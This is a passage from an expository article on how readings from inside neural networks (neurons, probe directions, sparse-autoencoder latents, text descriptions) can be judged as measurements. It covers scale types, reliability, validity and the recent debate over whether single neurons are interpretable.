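# Graded measurements inside neural networks: when a reading of activations, features or circuits counts as evidence

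## What can be read inside a neural network, and what makes a reading a measurement

An artificial neural network takes in numbers and transforms them through many layers of multiplication and addition. A program then turns the resulting numbers into a word, a label or a move in a game. An ordinary computer can store every step, so researchers can inspect all the intermediate numbers. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out from these numbers what a network has learned and why it behaves as it does.

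Much of this work produces a single number. A researcher runs a sentence through a language model, takes the values at some layer, applies a formula and reports, say, 0.83 as the degree to which the model treats the sentence as true. Safety researchers want such numbers because outputs alone can mislead. Good behaviour on a finite set of tests does not reveal which mechanism produced it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Deciding whether to trust the 0.83 is a measurement problem. Psychologists faced the same problem long ago with intelligence and anxiety, which also can't be observed directly, and much of the vocabulary below comes from them.

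### From text to activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. These vectors pass through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention layer consists of several attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last block, a final matrix turns the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

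An activation is any number, or vector of numbers, that the network computes on the way. Researchers most often read the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a plain sum. Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream after block $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

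where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are what the attention layer and the MLP of block $k$ add. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Because the residual stream is a sum, information stays in it until a later layer cancels it. A reading at block 20 may therefore pick up something that block 3 wrote and no block has changed since. Rotating the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, would give a model with exactly the same behaviour, so there is no particular reason to expect a single entry, such as entry 512, to mean anything by itself.

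### Neurons, directions and the tools that find them

In a transformer, a neuron is one entry of the MLP's inner layer. The nonlinear function acts on each of these entries separately, which distinguishes them from entries of the residual stream. Some neurons have an obvious role. Barez and colleagues recall that in 2015 and 2016, researchers inspecting older, recurrent networks by hand found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

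For that reason researchers mostly look at directions. A direction is a unit vector $\phi$ in the space of activations, and projecting an activation $h$ onto it gives one number:

$$r = \phi \cdot h = \phi_1 h_1 + \phi_2 h_2 + \dots + \phi_d h_d.$$

For example, if $\phi = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$, then $r = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2$. A readout is a fixed procedure, like this one, that turns activations into a number, and that number is a reading.

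Researchers hope to find a feature along a direction. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents in its activations, such as the current sentence being in French. Barez and colleagues count something as a feature only if it both predicts the property and causally affects the model's behaviour, which is a stricter condition. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that features lie along straight directions, so that the projection roughly gives a feature's strength. The survey treats it as an approximation that holds in some settings, and lists counterexamples.

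A probe is a small model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a labelled property from activations. For a yes-or-no property it computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ agrees with the labels. Given a few thousand words marked as nouns or other words, such a probe estimates from the residual stream whether the next word it meets is a noun. Apart from its length, $w$ is simply a direction that the labels picked out.

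Probes find only what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without labels. It is a separate small network, trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Its encoder and decoder are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}}\, z = \sum_i z_i d_i,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and $d_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{out}}$. Training minimises

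$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The left-hand term favors an accurate copy of the activation, and the right-hand term pushes most of the $z_i$ to zero. The columns $d_i$ are usually held at length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening the columns to compensate, without making the SAE any sparser.

Each unit of the SAE is a latent, with its own direction $d_i$ and its own value $z_i$ on every token, and the directions together form the dictionary. For a residual stream with 4,096 entries, an SAE with eight times as many latents has 32,768. Barez and colleagues report that common choices of $k$ run from 32 to 150 in the variant that keeps only the $k$ largest values on each token. A typical discovery would be a latent that is active on legal language and almost nowhere else. This latent is part of the SAE and is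 distinct from any legal language feature the model may have. The penalty on the $z_i$ can hold a latent's value down even where the feature is plainly present, an effect known as shrinkage, so the value depends partly on the SAE itself.

The last of these units is the circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that is said to carry out a particular behaviour. The standard example is a pair of attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. The first head records at each token which token came before it. The second uses these records to find what followed the current token last time, and copies it. Elhage and colleagues found that in their small models such "induction heads" develop only where there are at least two attention layers, because the second head uses the first head's output.

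### Superposition

A neuron in a real network does not always stand for one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. In the ideal case the paper describes, one neuron in an image classifier would fire only for the colour red and another only for a left-facing curve.

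Three features can be represented by arrows A, B and C, each of length 1, pointing from the centre of a clock face to twelve, four and eight o'clock. Only two arrows on a flat surface can be at right angles to each other, so three must overlap, and here every pair has a dot product of −½. When only A is present, at strength 1, the activation is arrow A itself. Its dot products with the arrows give readings of 1 for A and −½ for B and C, which are exactly right once a ReLU sets the negative values to zero. When A and B are both present at strength 1, the activation is the sum of their arrows, which points to two o'clock, and each reads ½ although neither has weakened. When all three are present at strength 1, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero.

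Interference is the error that other active features add to the reading of one feature. Representing more features than there are dimensions helps only if features rarely occur together, and the toy networks did so only under that condition. Given five features and two dimensions, a network represented only the two most important features when all five were common, and more when they were rare. Large models have thousands of dimensions, which can hold a great many directions nearly at right angles to each other, so the overlaps can be much smaller than in two dimensions.

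Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons are what we would expect if it were true, but *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* calls them suggestive evidence, not proof, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons became polysemantic even though there was room for every feature.

### Four kinds of scale

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation can be measured. Its members argued for seven years and did not agree. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, thought they were arguing about the meaning of the word "measurement". He defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and different rules produce different kinds of scale. To identify the kind of scale, one asks how much the numbers could change and still serve their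 purpose.

| Scale | Harmless changes | What the numbers support | Example inside a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any swap of one label for another | Counts, the most common class | A probe's output of 0, 1 or 2 for an empty, black or white square on a game board |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Median, percentiles | A probe's score that serves only to rank statements from least to most doubtful |
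| Interval | $x' = ax + b$ (with $a > 0$) | Mean, standard deviation | Position along a direction, counted from the average activation on some reference texts |
| Ratio | $x' = ax$ (with $a > 0$) | All of these, and "twice as much" | Length of the vector that an attention head adds to the residual stream |

Temperature in Celsius is Stevens's own example of an interval scale. Its zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. The zero in the table's interval example is also a convention, because another set of reference texts would put it somewhere else.

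The same reading can also sit on two different scales, depending on what it is meant to measure. As a measurement of a vector, a projection is as sound as a length in centimetres. As a measure of how strongly a model doubts a statement, it may be only ordinal, even if the software prints it to four decimal places, because the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the step from 1 to 2 covers as much doubt as the step from 3 to 4.

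Researchers disagree about how strictly to apply the scheme. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates Stevens's principle as using only statistics that remain valid under every legitimate change of the numbers. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who build the typology into statistical software ignore decades of criticism and of progress in data analysis. Stevens himself admitted that psychologists routinely average ordinal scores and often learn something from doing so, and he asked mainly for caution in the conclusions. For readings from a network, the scheme is most useful as a check on claims such as "the model is twice as confident here".

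### Reliability

A measurement is reliable if it gives much the same result when somebody repeats it under conditions that should not matter. Classical test theory, the oldest formal treatment, splits each observed score $X$ into two parts:

$$X = T + E.$$

The true score $T$ is the average that endless repetitions of the same procedure would give, and $E$ is whatever error remains on one occasion. If the errors average out to zero and have no correlation with the true scores, the variances add up, and reliability is the share of the total that is true variance:

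$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}.$$

Suppose that true readings vary across a set of prompts with a standard deviation of 10, and that the error has a standard deviation of 5. Reliability is then 100/125, or 0.8. On a more uniform set of prompts, where true readings have a standard deviation of only 5, the reliability of the same readout falls to 25/50, or 0.5. *Classical Test Theory*, a textbook chapter, concludes that reliability is a property of scores in a population, not of an instrument.

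Neither $T$ nor $E$ can be read from a single score, but if the errors of two repetitions are independent and equally large, the correlation between the two sets of scores estimates $\rho$. *Reliability*, a chapter in another textbook, this one on psychological assessment, warns that these assumptions often fail. They can easily fail for probes, because two probes trained on overlapping sets of labelled examples will share some of their mistakes, and their agreement will then overstate how reliable they are.

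Measuring a neural network also requires deciding what counts as a repetition. The same weights and input give the same activations, apart from rounding, so running the model again tests nothing. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), which covers behavioural tests of AI models, suggests varying the prompt's wording and the random seed, among other things. For a probe, one would also vary the sample of examples used to train it.

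A measurement can be highly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. An error that recurs on every repetition becomes part of $T$, the term for the true score. A mathematics test in English, given to pupils who read English poorly, will rank them consistently, but partly by how well they read English. A probe meant to detect lying that actually responds to the word "not" would be just as consistent.

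### Validity

Validity is the extent to which a measurement reflects what it is said to measure. *Validity*, from the same textbook on psychological assessment, ties it to an interpretation and a use, so whether a probe is valid depends on how its readings are interpreted and what they are used for. A reading might be good enough to choose which transcripts a person should check and still be a poor reason to shut a system down.

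*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the classic account of test validity. Criterion validity is how well a test correlates with an agreed outcome, measured either later (predictive validity) or at the same time (concurrent validity). For example, comparing a reading taken before a model answers with whether the answer turns out to be false is a predictive check. Content validity is how fairly the test items sample the whole range of cases. Construct validity matters when no single outcome is good enough to define the quality being measured, as is surely true of "what the model believes".

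In their worked example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. As a prediction of sweating, that figure needs no interpretation. The claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety does need support, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. The test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. The negligible correlations matter as much as the high ones because they make the ambition theory hard to defend.

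In psychology, a measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same quality, and discriminant validity if it does not agree with measures of different qualities. *Validity* shows why discriminant validity is needed with the example of counting backwards by sevens. People with schizophrenia, anxiety or depression all do badly at this task, so a poor result does not point to any one of these conditions in particular. A deception probe that also gave high scores to fiction, sarcasm and honest mistakes would have the same defect.

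A probe could in principle become more reliable than its imperfect labels, as the thermometer became more reliable than the human sense of hot and cold, the poor standard it was first judged against. Mercury roughly agreed with touch but gave more regular results, and physicists eventually trusted it over touch. Cronbach and Meehl call this the "bootstraps" effect. It could happen with a probe only if the probe's readings showed regularities of their own, as the thermometer's did with melting points and the pressure of gases.

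### Three claims that a reading may support

Researchers use readings from inside a network to support three claims: that a property can be decoded from the activations, that the model uses that property, and that the number tracks the property's degree. They often treat evidence for one claim as evidence for the others. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) traces the most overconfident claims in the recent literature to people who used one technique without checking the result with others.

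Decoding is the most modest of the three. In a well-known case, researchers probed the activations of a model trained on the board game Othello for the state of each of the 64 squares. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes did badly at first and nonlinear ones were needed, until later work found a linear encoding. When a linear probe succeeds, it shows that the activations contain the information in a form that a flat boundary can separate. Even this conclusion requires a comparison, because a flexible enough probe may compute the property itself from information that the model never combined.

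Even a highly accurate probe does not show that the model uses the property. Later layers take in the residual stream only through their own projections, and the property may lie along a direction that none of them picks up. To test whether the model uses it, one has to remove part of the activation (ablation), replace it with the corresponding part from another input (patching), or add a multiple of the direction (steering), and see whether behaviour changes. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites studies that used probe directions to steer models. A successful intervention does not rule out other representations of the same property. Barez and colleagues note that even when one direction turns a model's refusals on and off, the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

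A graded reading most naturally suggests a claim about degree, but neither of the other tests settles that claim. A probe trained on yes-or-no labels can separate the two classes perfectly while ordering the cases within each class at random. Removing a direction can change behaviour even if the model's behaviour depends only on whether the value exceeds some threshold. A value that tracks the property closely may also go unused by the model, just as a wall thermometer may closely follow a room's temperature while the boiler runs off a different sensor. Testing degree requires cases in which the property is present in known and differing amounts, including the intermediate amounts that yes-or-no labels leave out.

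## Choosing which internal quantity to read

Suppose a safety team wants to measure the level of harmfulness a language model internally assigns to a user's request. The model computes a huge number of values while processing the request, and the team could get a reading from them in at least six ways.

| Candidate | What the number is | What it needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | One entry of an MLP's inner layer | No training or labels, but somebody has to find the neuron | Whatever other neurons contribute to the same property |
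| Supervised direction | Projection of the activation onto one direction | Labelled examples | Anything nobody labelled |
| SAE latent | Value of one unit of a sparse autoencoder | No labels, but a large training run and an interpretation of the latent | Whatever the SAE fails to copy or assigns to other latents |
| Subspace | Several coordinates, or one number computed from them | Labels or some other way to find the directions, and a choice of how many to keep | Everything outside the subspace |
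| Output margin | Difference between the scores of two possible next tokens | No training, but a question and two answers | Whatever the model represents without expressing it in those answers |
| Text description | None, until somebody scores the text | A second model that writes the description | Degree |

A neuron is the easiest of these to read, because the model already computes its value. In many current models that value can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and researchers call the two ends the neuron's poles. The MLP multiplies the value by a fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream. Researchers can therefore describe a neuron by the inputs that drive it or by what it adds to the stream, and the two descriptions do not always match.

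The simplest supervised direction does not even require a trained probe. The team averages the activations for a set of harmful requests, does the same for a set of harmless ones, and takes the difference:

$$\phi = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}.$$

Every other difference between the two sets also goes into $\phi$. If the harmful requests are mostly about chemistry and the harmless ones mostly about cooking, a student's innocent question about acids may get a high reading.

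Reading a subspace measures the activation $h$ along several directions at once. If the columns of a matrix $Q$ are $k$ perpendicular unit vectors, the reading is the list of $k$ numbers $Q^\top h$. This suits properties that need more than one number, such as the day of the week, whose values lie on a circular loop according to Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks*. Reducing the list to a single number, such as its distance from the origin, loses information. For example, (3, 4) and (−3, −4) are both at distance 5 but lie on opposite sides of the origin.

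For the output margin, the team can ask the model whether the request is harmful and compare the scores $s$ of "Yes" and "No" before the model turns them into probabilities:

$$m = s_{\text{Yes}} - s_{\text{No}} = \ln \frac{p_{\text{Yes}}}{p_{\text{No}}}.$$

If the model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the margin is ln 3, or about 1.1. A margin of zero means that the two answers are equally likely. Since each score is the product of the final activation and one row of the model's last matrix, the margin is also a reading along a direction set by the model's own weights. But it measures the model's tendency to give an answer, so if developers had trained a model to answer "No" to every such question, the margin would be negative even for requests that the model internally represents as harmful.

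### The unit as a hypothesis

Researchers who choose a quantity to read are assuming something about where the property is. If they read one neuron, they assume that it carries enough of the property, and if they read a direction, they assume that the property varies along a straight line. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers should treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis and test it. They think people tend instead to start with a favourite unit, get a promising result, and conclude that the model is organised at that level.

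In the prefrontal cortex, neuroscientists can decode task variables from the activity of a whole population of neurons even after excluding the neurons that respond selectively to those variables, so studying only the selective neurons would miss much of the information. Similarly, in artificial networks, a unit's selectivity is sometimes a poor guide to how much performance depends on it. But Hu and colleagues also cite experiments in which manipulating individual interpretable units changed the network's behaviour, so single neurons are not ruled out.

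They set out five principles, plus a "Principle 0" that every inference depends on how the measurement was made. Activation patching, for instance, can give different results depending on how the researcher corrupts the input and which metric they use. After choosing a unit, a researcher asks whether the model uses the information in it, what the unit does with that information, how it fits together with other units, and what stays the same when conditions change. The answer to the last question can overturn the choice of unit. In some studies, a circuit's components changed across training and model size while its algorithm stayed much the same, so a researcher tracking one attention head could have mistaken a change in that head for a change in the algorithm.

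They advise checking the neighbouring levels in both directions, though the safety team doesn't have to search every possible level. If the team finds a neuron that fires on harmful requests, it can train a probe on the other neurons and see how well the probe still detects those requests. If it starts from a direction in the residual stream, it can check whether a handful of neurons would work as well.

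### Why an SAE does not settle the choice

The units that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds depend a good deal on the SAE, so training one is a less reliable way round this problem than it first seemed. The hope was that training would find the model's own units without anyone having to guess.

The training objective explains why. Let $a$ and $b$ be perpendicular unit vectors for "red" and "car", and let the activation on a red car be $a + b$. An SAE with one latent for each reconstructs this perfectly with two values of 1, and has a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. An SAE with a "red car" latent pointing along $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ also reconstructs it perfectly, but with a single value of $\sqrt{2}$ and a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. If red cars are common enough to be worth a latent, training will favour the "red car" latent. The "red" latent is then zero on a red car, even though the activation's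 component along $a$ is still 1.

This is usually called absorption, in which a specialised latent takes over a broader property. In splitting, a concept is spread over several latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn that because of both effects, an inactive latent does not mean that the information is absent. This is a serious problem for a graded reading, since zero is by far a latent's most common value.

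*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), by Leask and colleagues, tested whether SAEs find a canonical set of units. They moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same activations. Some improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction of those activations, so its dictionary had been incomplete. Others could replace existing latents. A very large SAE might be more complete, but its latents may not be the smallest units. When Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first, many latents split into more general ones. For example, a latent for Einstein split into parts that included "scientist" and "Germany". Hu and colleagues cite this work for their conclusion that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. They add that separately trained SAEs can learn different individual features but the same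 subspaces.

An SAE's settings affect how many of the true features it recovers. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment on synthetic data built from 128 known features, using an SAE that keeps only the $K$ largest values. It recovered 98.4% of the features with $K$ at 20, but only 23.4% with $K$ at 50. Nobody can run this check on a language model, because its true features are unknown. It seems best to treat a latent's value as a reading from a particular SAE, and to report that SAE's size, layer and sparsity with it.

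### SAE latents against plain probes

A set of units can be useful without being canonical. If SAE latents correspond even roughly to concepts, a classifier built from a few of them should need fewer labels than one built from raw activations, and should be less likely to rely on spurious correlations in the training data.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared probes on sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents with ordinary probes on 113 labelled datasets. It made the task harder in ways that ought to have favoured the SAEs: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a toolkit of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

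The advantage of SAE probes over ordinary probes can depend on the baseline. In one comparison, SAE probes that combined information from all the tokens of a text looked better at first, but Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the advantage shrank once the ordinary probes could also combine tokens, using learned weights. Other researchers had reported good results for SAE classifiers on Google's Gemma models against baselines that read only the last token. Lamsiyah and colleagues don't attribute the whole disagreement to the choice of baseline, because the studies also differ in other respects.

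Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on SAEs the same year. The team trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, and probes that used a few SAE latents did worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompt than plain linear probes did. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

Later comparisons of steering complicate the earlier results but do not reverse them. In a benchmark for steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer in a chosen language, a difference-in-means direction in the residual stream scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the same method applied to SAE latents scored 42.3. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the first pipeline as a whole clearly did better, but the two used different layers (20 and 25), so the SAE may not account for the entire gap. *Methodological disaster zone* also lists AxBench, which found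 that simple baselines beat SAEs at steering, and a reply arguing that SAEs can beat those baselines.

If the team knows which property it wants to measure and has labels for it, a supervised direction is the one to try first and the baseline an SAE latent has to outperform. SAEs are more useful when the team doesn't know what to look for. Browsing the latents active on strange transcripts may reveal a property no one had thought to label, and the team can then collect examples and train a probe for it.

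### The dispute over single neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) largely because neurons seemed too messy to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a mistake. He had helped build the case against neurons while at OpenAI, and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup.

The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape, which both share. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds that fox faces and V-shaped flames also activate it, while round shapes lower its activation. Cammarata proposes that neurons mostly grow by "recursive generalization", spreading from one meaning to related ones during training. One language neuron first detected "iy",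 then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might well call it an arbitrary mixture.

For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits, and he acknowledges that the criterion is soft. The share depends on the layer, how weak an activation still counts, and what counts as "one thing", such as whether similar idioms in two languages have one meaning or two. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which he counts as related. Considering only strong activations, in small samples, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He says he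 included an overall score mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a more widely quoted pair of numbers. In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI judged 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable, while he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The sampling error for 500 neurons, about 4 percentage points either way, is too small to explain the gap, but the two figures measure different things.

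*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of each neuron. A model then used the explanation to guess the neuron's activations on some text, and the score measured how well the guesses matched the real values. OpenAI reported over 1,000 explanations with a score of at least 0.8, which is about 0.3% of the model's 307,200 neurons. The 1.7% figure comes from what Cammarata calls "our most generous measure". A neuron could fail because it had no single meaning or because GPT-4 explained it badly. The newer 70% figure is a judgement about whether a neuron has one main meaning, made with much better tools, and a neuron can pass without anybody predicting its activations closely. The jump from 1.7% to 70% therefore reflects changes in both the criterion and the tools, and separating their contributions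 would require applying one criterion to the same neurons with both sets of tools. thezvi, a newsletter that reviewed the reactions, makes the same complaint about the more dramatic comparison of 1.7% with 90%, which also involves two different models.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. His main objection is that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. This is a real concern, because a broad enough concept can cover any list of examples. The V-shape account is somewhat less open to this objection because it makes predictions. Hindustan Times reports that the neuron fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

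Nanda also doubts that understanding what single neurons do will give a complete picture, since a harmless-looking neuron might do something quite different in combination with others. Other critics were harsher. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

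Part of the trouble is that "one meaning" has several definitions. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 conference paper, lists five: the unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, it reliably detects one concept, a short description covers its behaviour, it plays one causal role, or it can't be split into smaller parts. A unit can meet one of these definitions but not another.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds to prompts about a password-cracking tool and to prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs look unrelated, but its output has a single effect, which is to add the name "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). Looking at outputs in this way, they found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same moment in about 1% or fewer of the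 cases they sampled. This is a weaker claim than saying a neuron has one meaning overall, because it would still hold for a neuron that added "John" in one context and "insulin" in another.

Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also moves towards describing neurons by their roles. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. They grouped each neuron's activity into "modes" according to which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had a single mode or one that overwhelmingly dominated. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each forward pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

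How far this extends to other models is less clear. inneratom-ai (2026) measured 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, with the share falling from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 to 21.5% in the largest. But because larger models have far more neurons, the number needed on each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. According to the same post, Goodfire had left one always-active expert untouched, and counting it raises the share kept in Goodfire's own model from about 8% to about 18%. Even if every neuron had a perfectly clean meaning, reading one would cover only a tiny part of what the model was doing.

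SAEs may have no advantage over MLP neurons here. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents. This makes neurons a serious candidate again, and using them doesn't require a second network. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons generally beat keyword search at detecting harmful text but usually do worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As with SAEs, a safety team that already has labels will therefore usually do better with a trained classifier.

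Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence when their values are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that descriptions of the neurons are also most precise in those ranges. A neuron's value at the 80th percentile may therefore be very weak evidence of how much of the property is present.

### Descriptions in words

A sentence describing an activation can express things that no single label captures and mention a property that nobody thought to look for, but it can also be fluent and wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. They checked whether each neuron fired on all the texts that fitted its explanation and on no others, and whether it had a causal effect on how the model handled the concept in the explanation. Even the most confident explanations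 had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no such effect.

Tigges and colleagues put newer neuron descriptions through several tests. In one, a judge model that saw only the description distinguished passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is easy to rule out, however, so the description "place names" would do well even if the neuron responded only to Colorado. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore ask for hard negatives, which are texts that are close to the description but should not activate the neuron. A more demanding test required the description to give some information about how strongly the neuron fired. It replaced the neuron's activations with values that a model had guessed from the description, token by token. Where the neuron was strongly active, the guessed values repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by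 switching it off.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (2026) apply the idea of reconstruction to whole activations. An SAE squeezes an activation through a short list of active latents, whereas a natural language autoencoder squeezes it through a piece of text. One model writes a description of the activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the copy $\hat h$ comes to the original $h$, the better the description. A common way to put such closeness on a scale is the fraction of variance explained,

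$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation and the sums run over many examples. If guessing the average every time gives a total squared error of 100 and rebuilding from the descriptions gives 30, the score is 0.7.

This 0.7 measures how much of the activations the text preserved, not the amount of anything in the model's state. The text may describe a dozen things at once. If harmfulness takes up only a small part of the activation, a true statement about it may barely raise the score, and a false one may barely lower it. A false statement may also have little effect because the second model has learned to ignore such statements.

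The words in a description also don't form a scale. If the model is described as "somewhat suspicious" of one request and "very suspicious" of another, the difference might come from the activations or from the writing habits of the model that produced the text. A judge asked to rate each description from 0 to 10 would be rating the wording. The safety team could instead generate many descriptions of the same activation and count how often they mention harm. This is repeatable, but a property could be mentioned in every description and still be weak. It would be more direct to use the description as a suggestion of what to measure, collect requests that differ in the property it describes, and find a direction whose readings the team can check against those requests.

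## Turning activations into a graded scale

A safety team that has decided to measure harmfulness with a supervised direction still has to turn that direction into a usable number. Teams usually collect contrasting inputs, choose a layer and token positions, fit the direction, project activations onto it, average over tokens, normalise the result and calibrate it on held-out data. Every step involves choices that change the number, so a reading is hard to interpret without a record of those choices.

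### Inputs, layers and tokens

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, give an unusually complete recipe for turning activations into a graded scale. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, each story about a character who feels that emotion. They averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then over all the stories for that emotion. They then subtracted the mean across emotions from each emotion's average, which gave one direction per emotion.

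These directions sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the team ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the principal components of the activations, which are the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. It then removed from each emotion direction $\phi$ its overlap with the top components $u_j$:

$$\phi' = \phi - \sum_j (\phi \cdot u_j)\, u_j.$$

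Sofroniew and colleagues removed enough components to cover 50% of the variance in the neutral text. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same method to Llama-3.1-8B, but uses 12 emotions with 300 stories each and removes enough components to cover 85%. It also reads each message only at its last token, although the directions come from averages over many tokens. Because of these differences, a reading of 2 for "afraid" would mean something different in each project.

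Contrasting inputs work best in pairs that differ only in the property being measured, such as a request to open the lock on one's own door and the same request about a neighbour's. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that subtraction then cancels whatever the two inputs share. Pairs also have to stay together when researchers divide the data for fitting and testing. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) probed models for whether answers to medical exam questions were correct, and kept the right and wrong answer to each question on the same side of the split. Otherwise they would have tested the probe on questions they had used to fit it.

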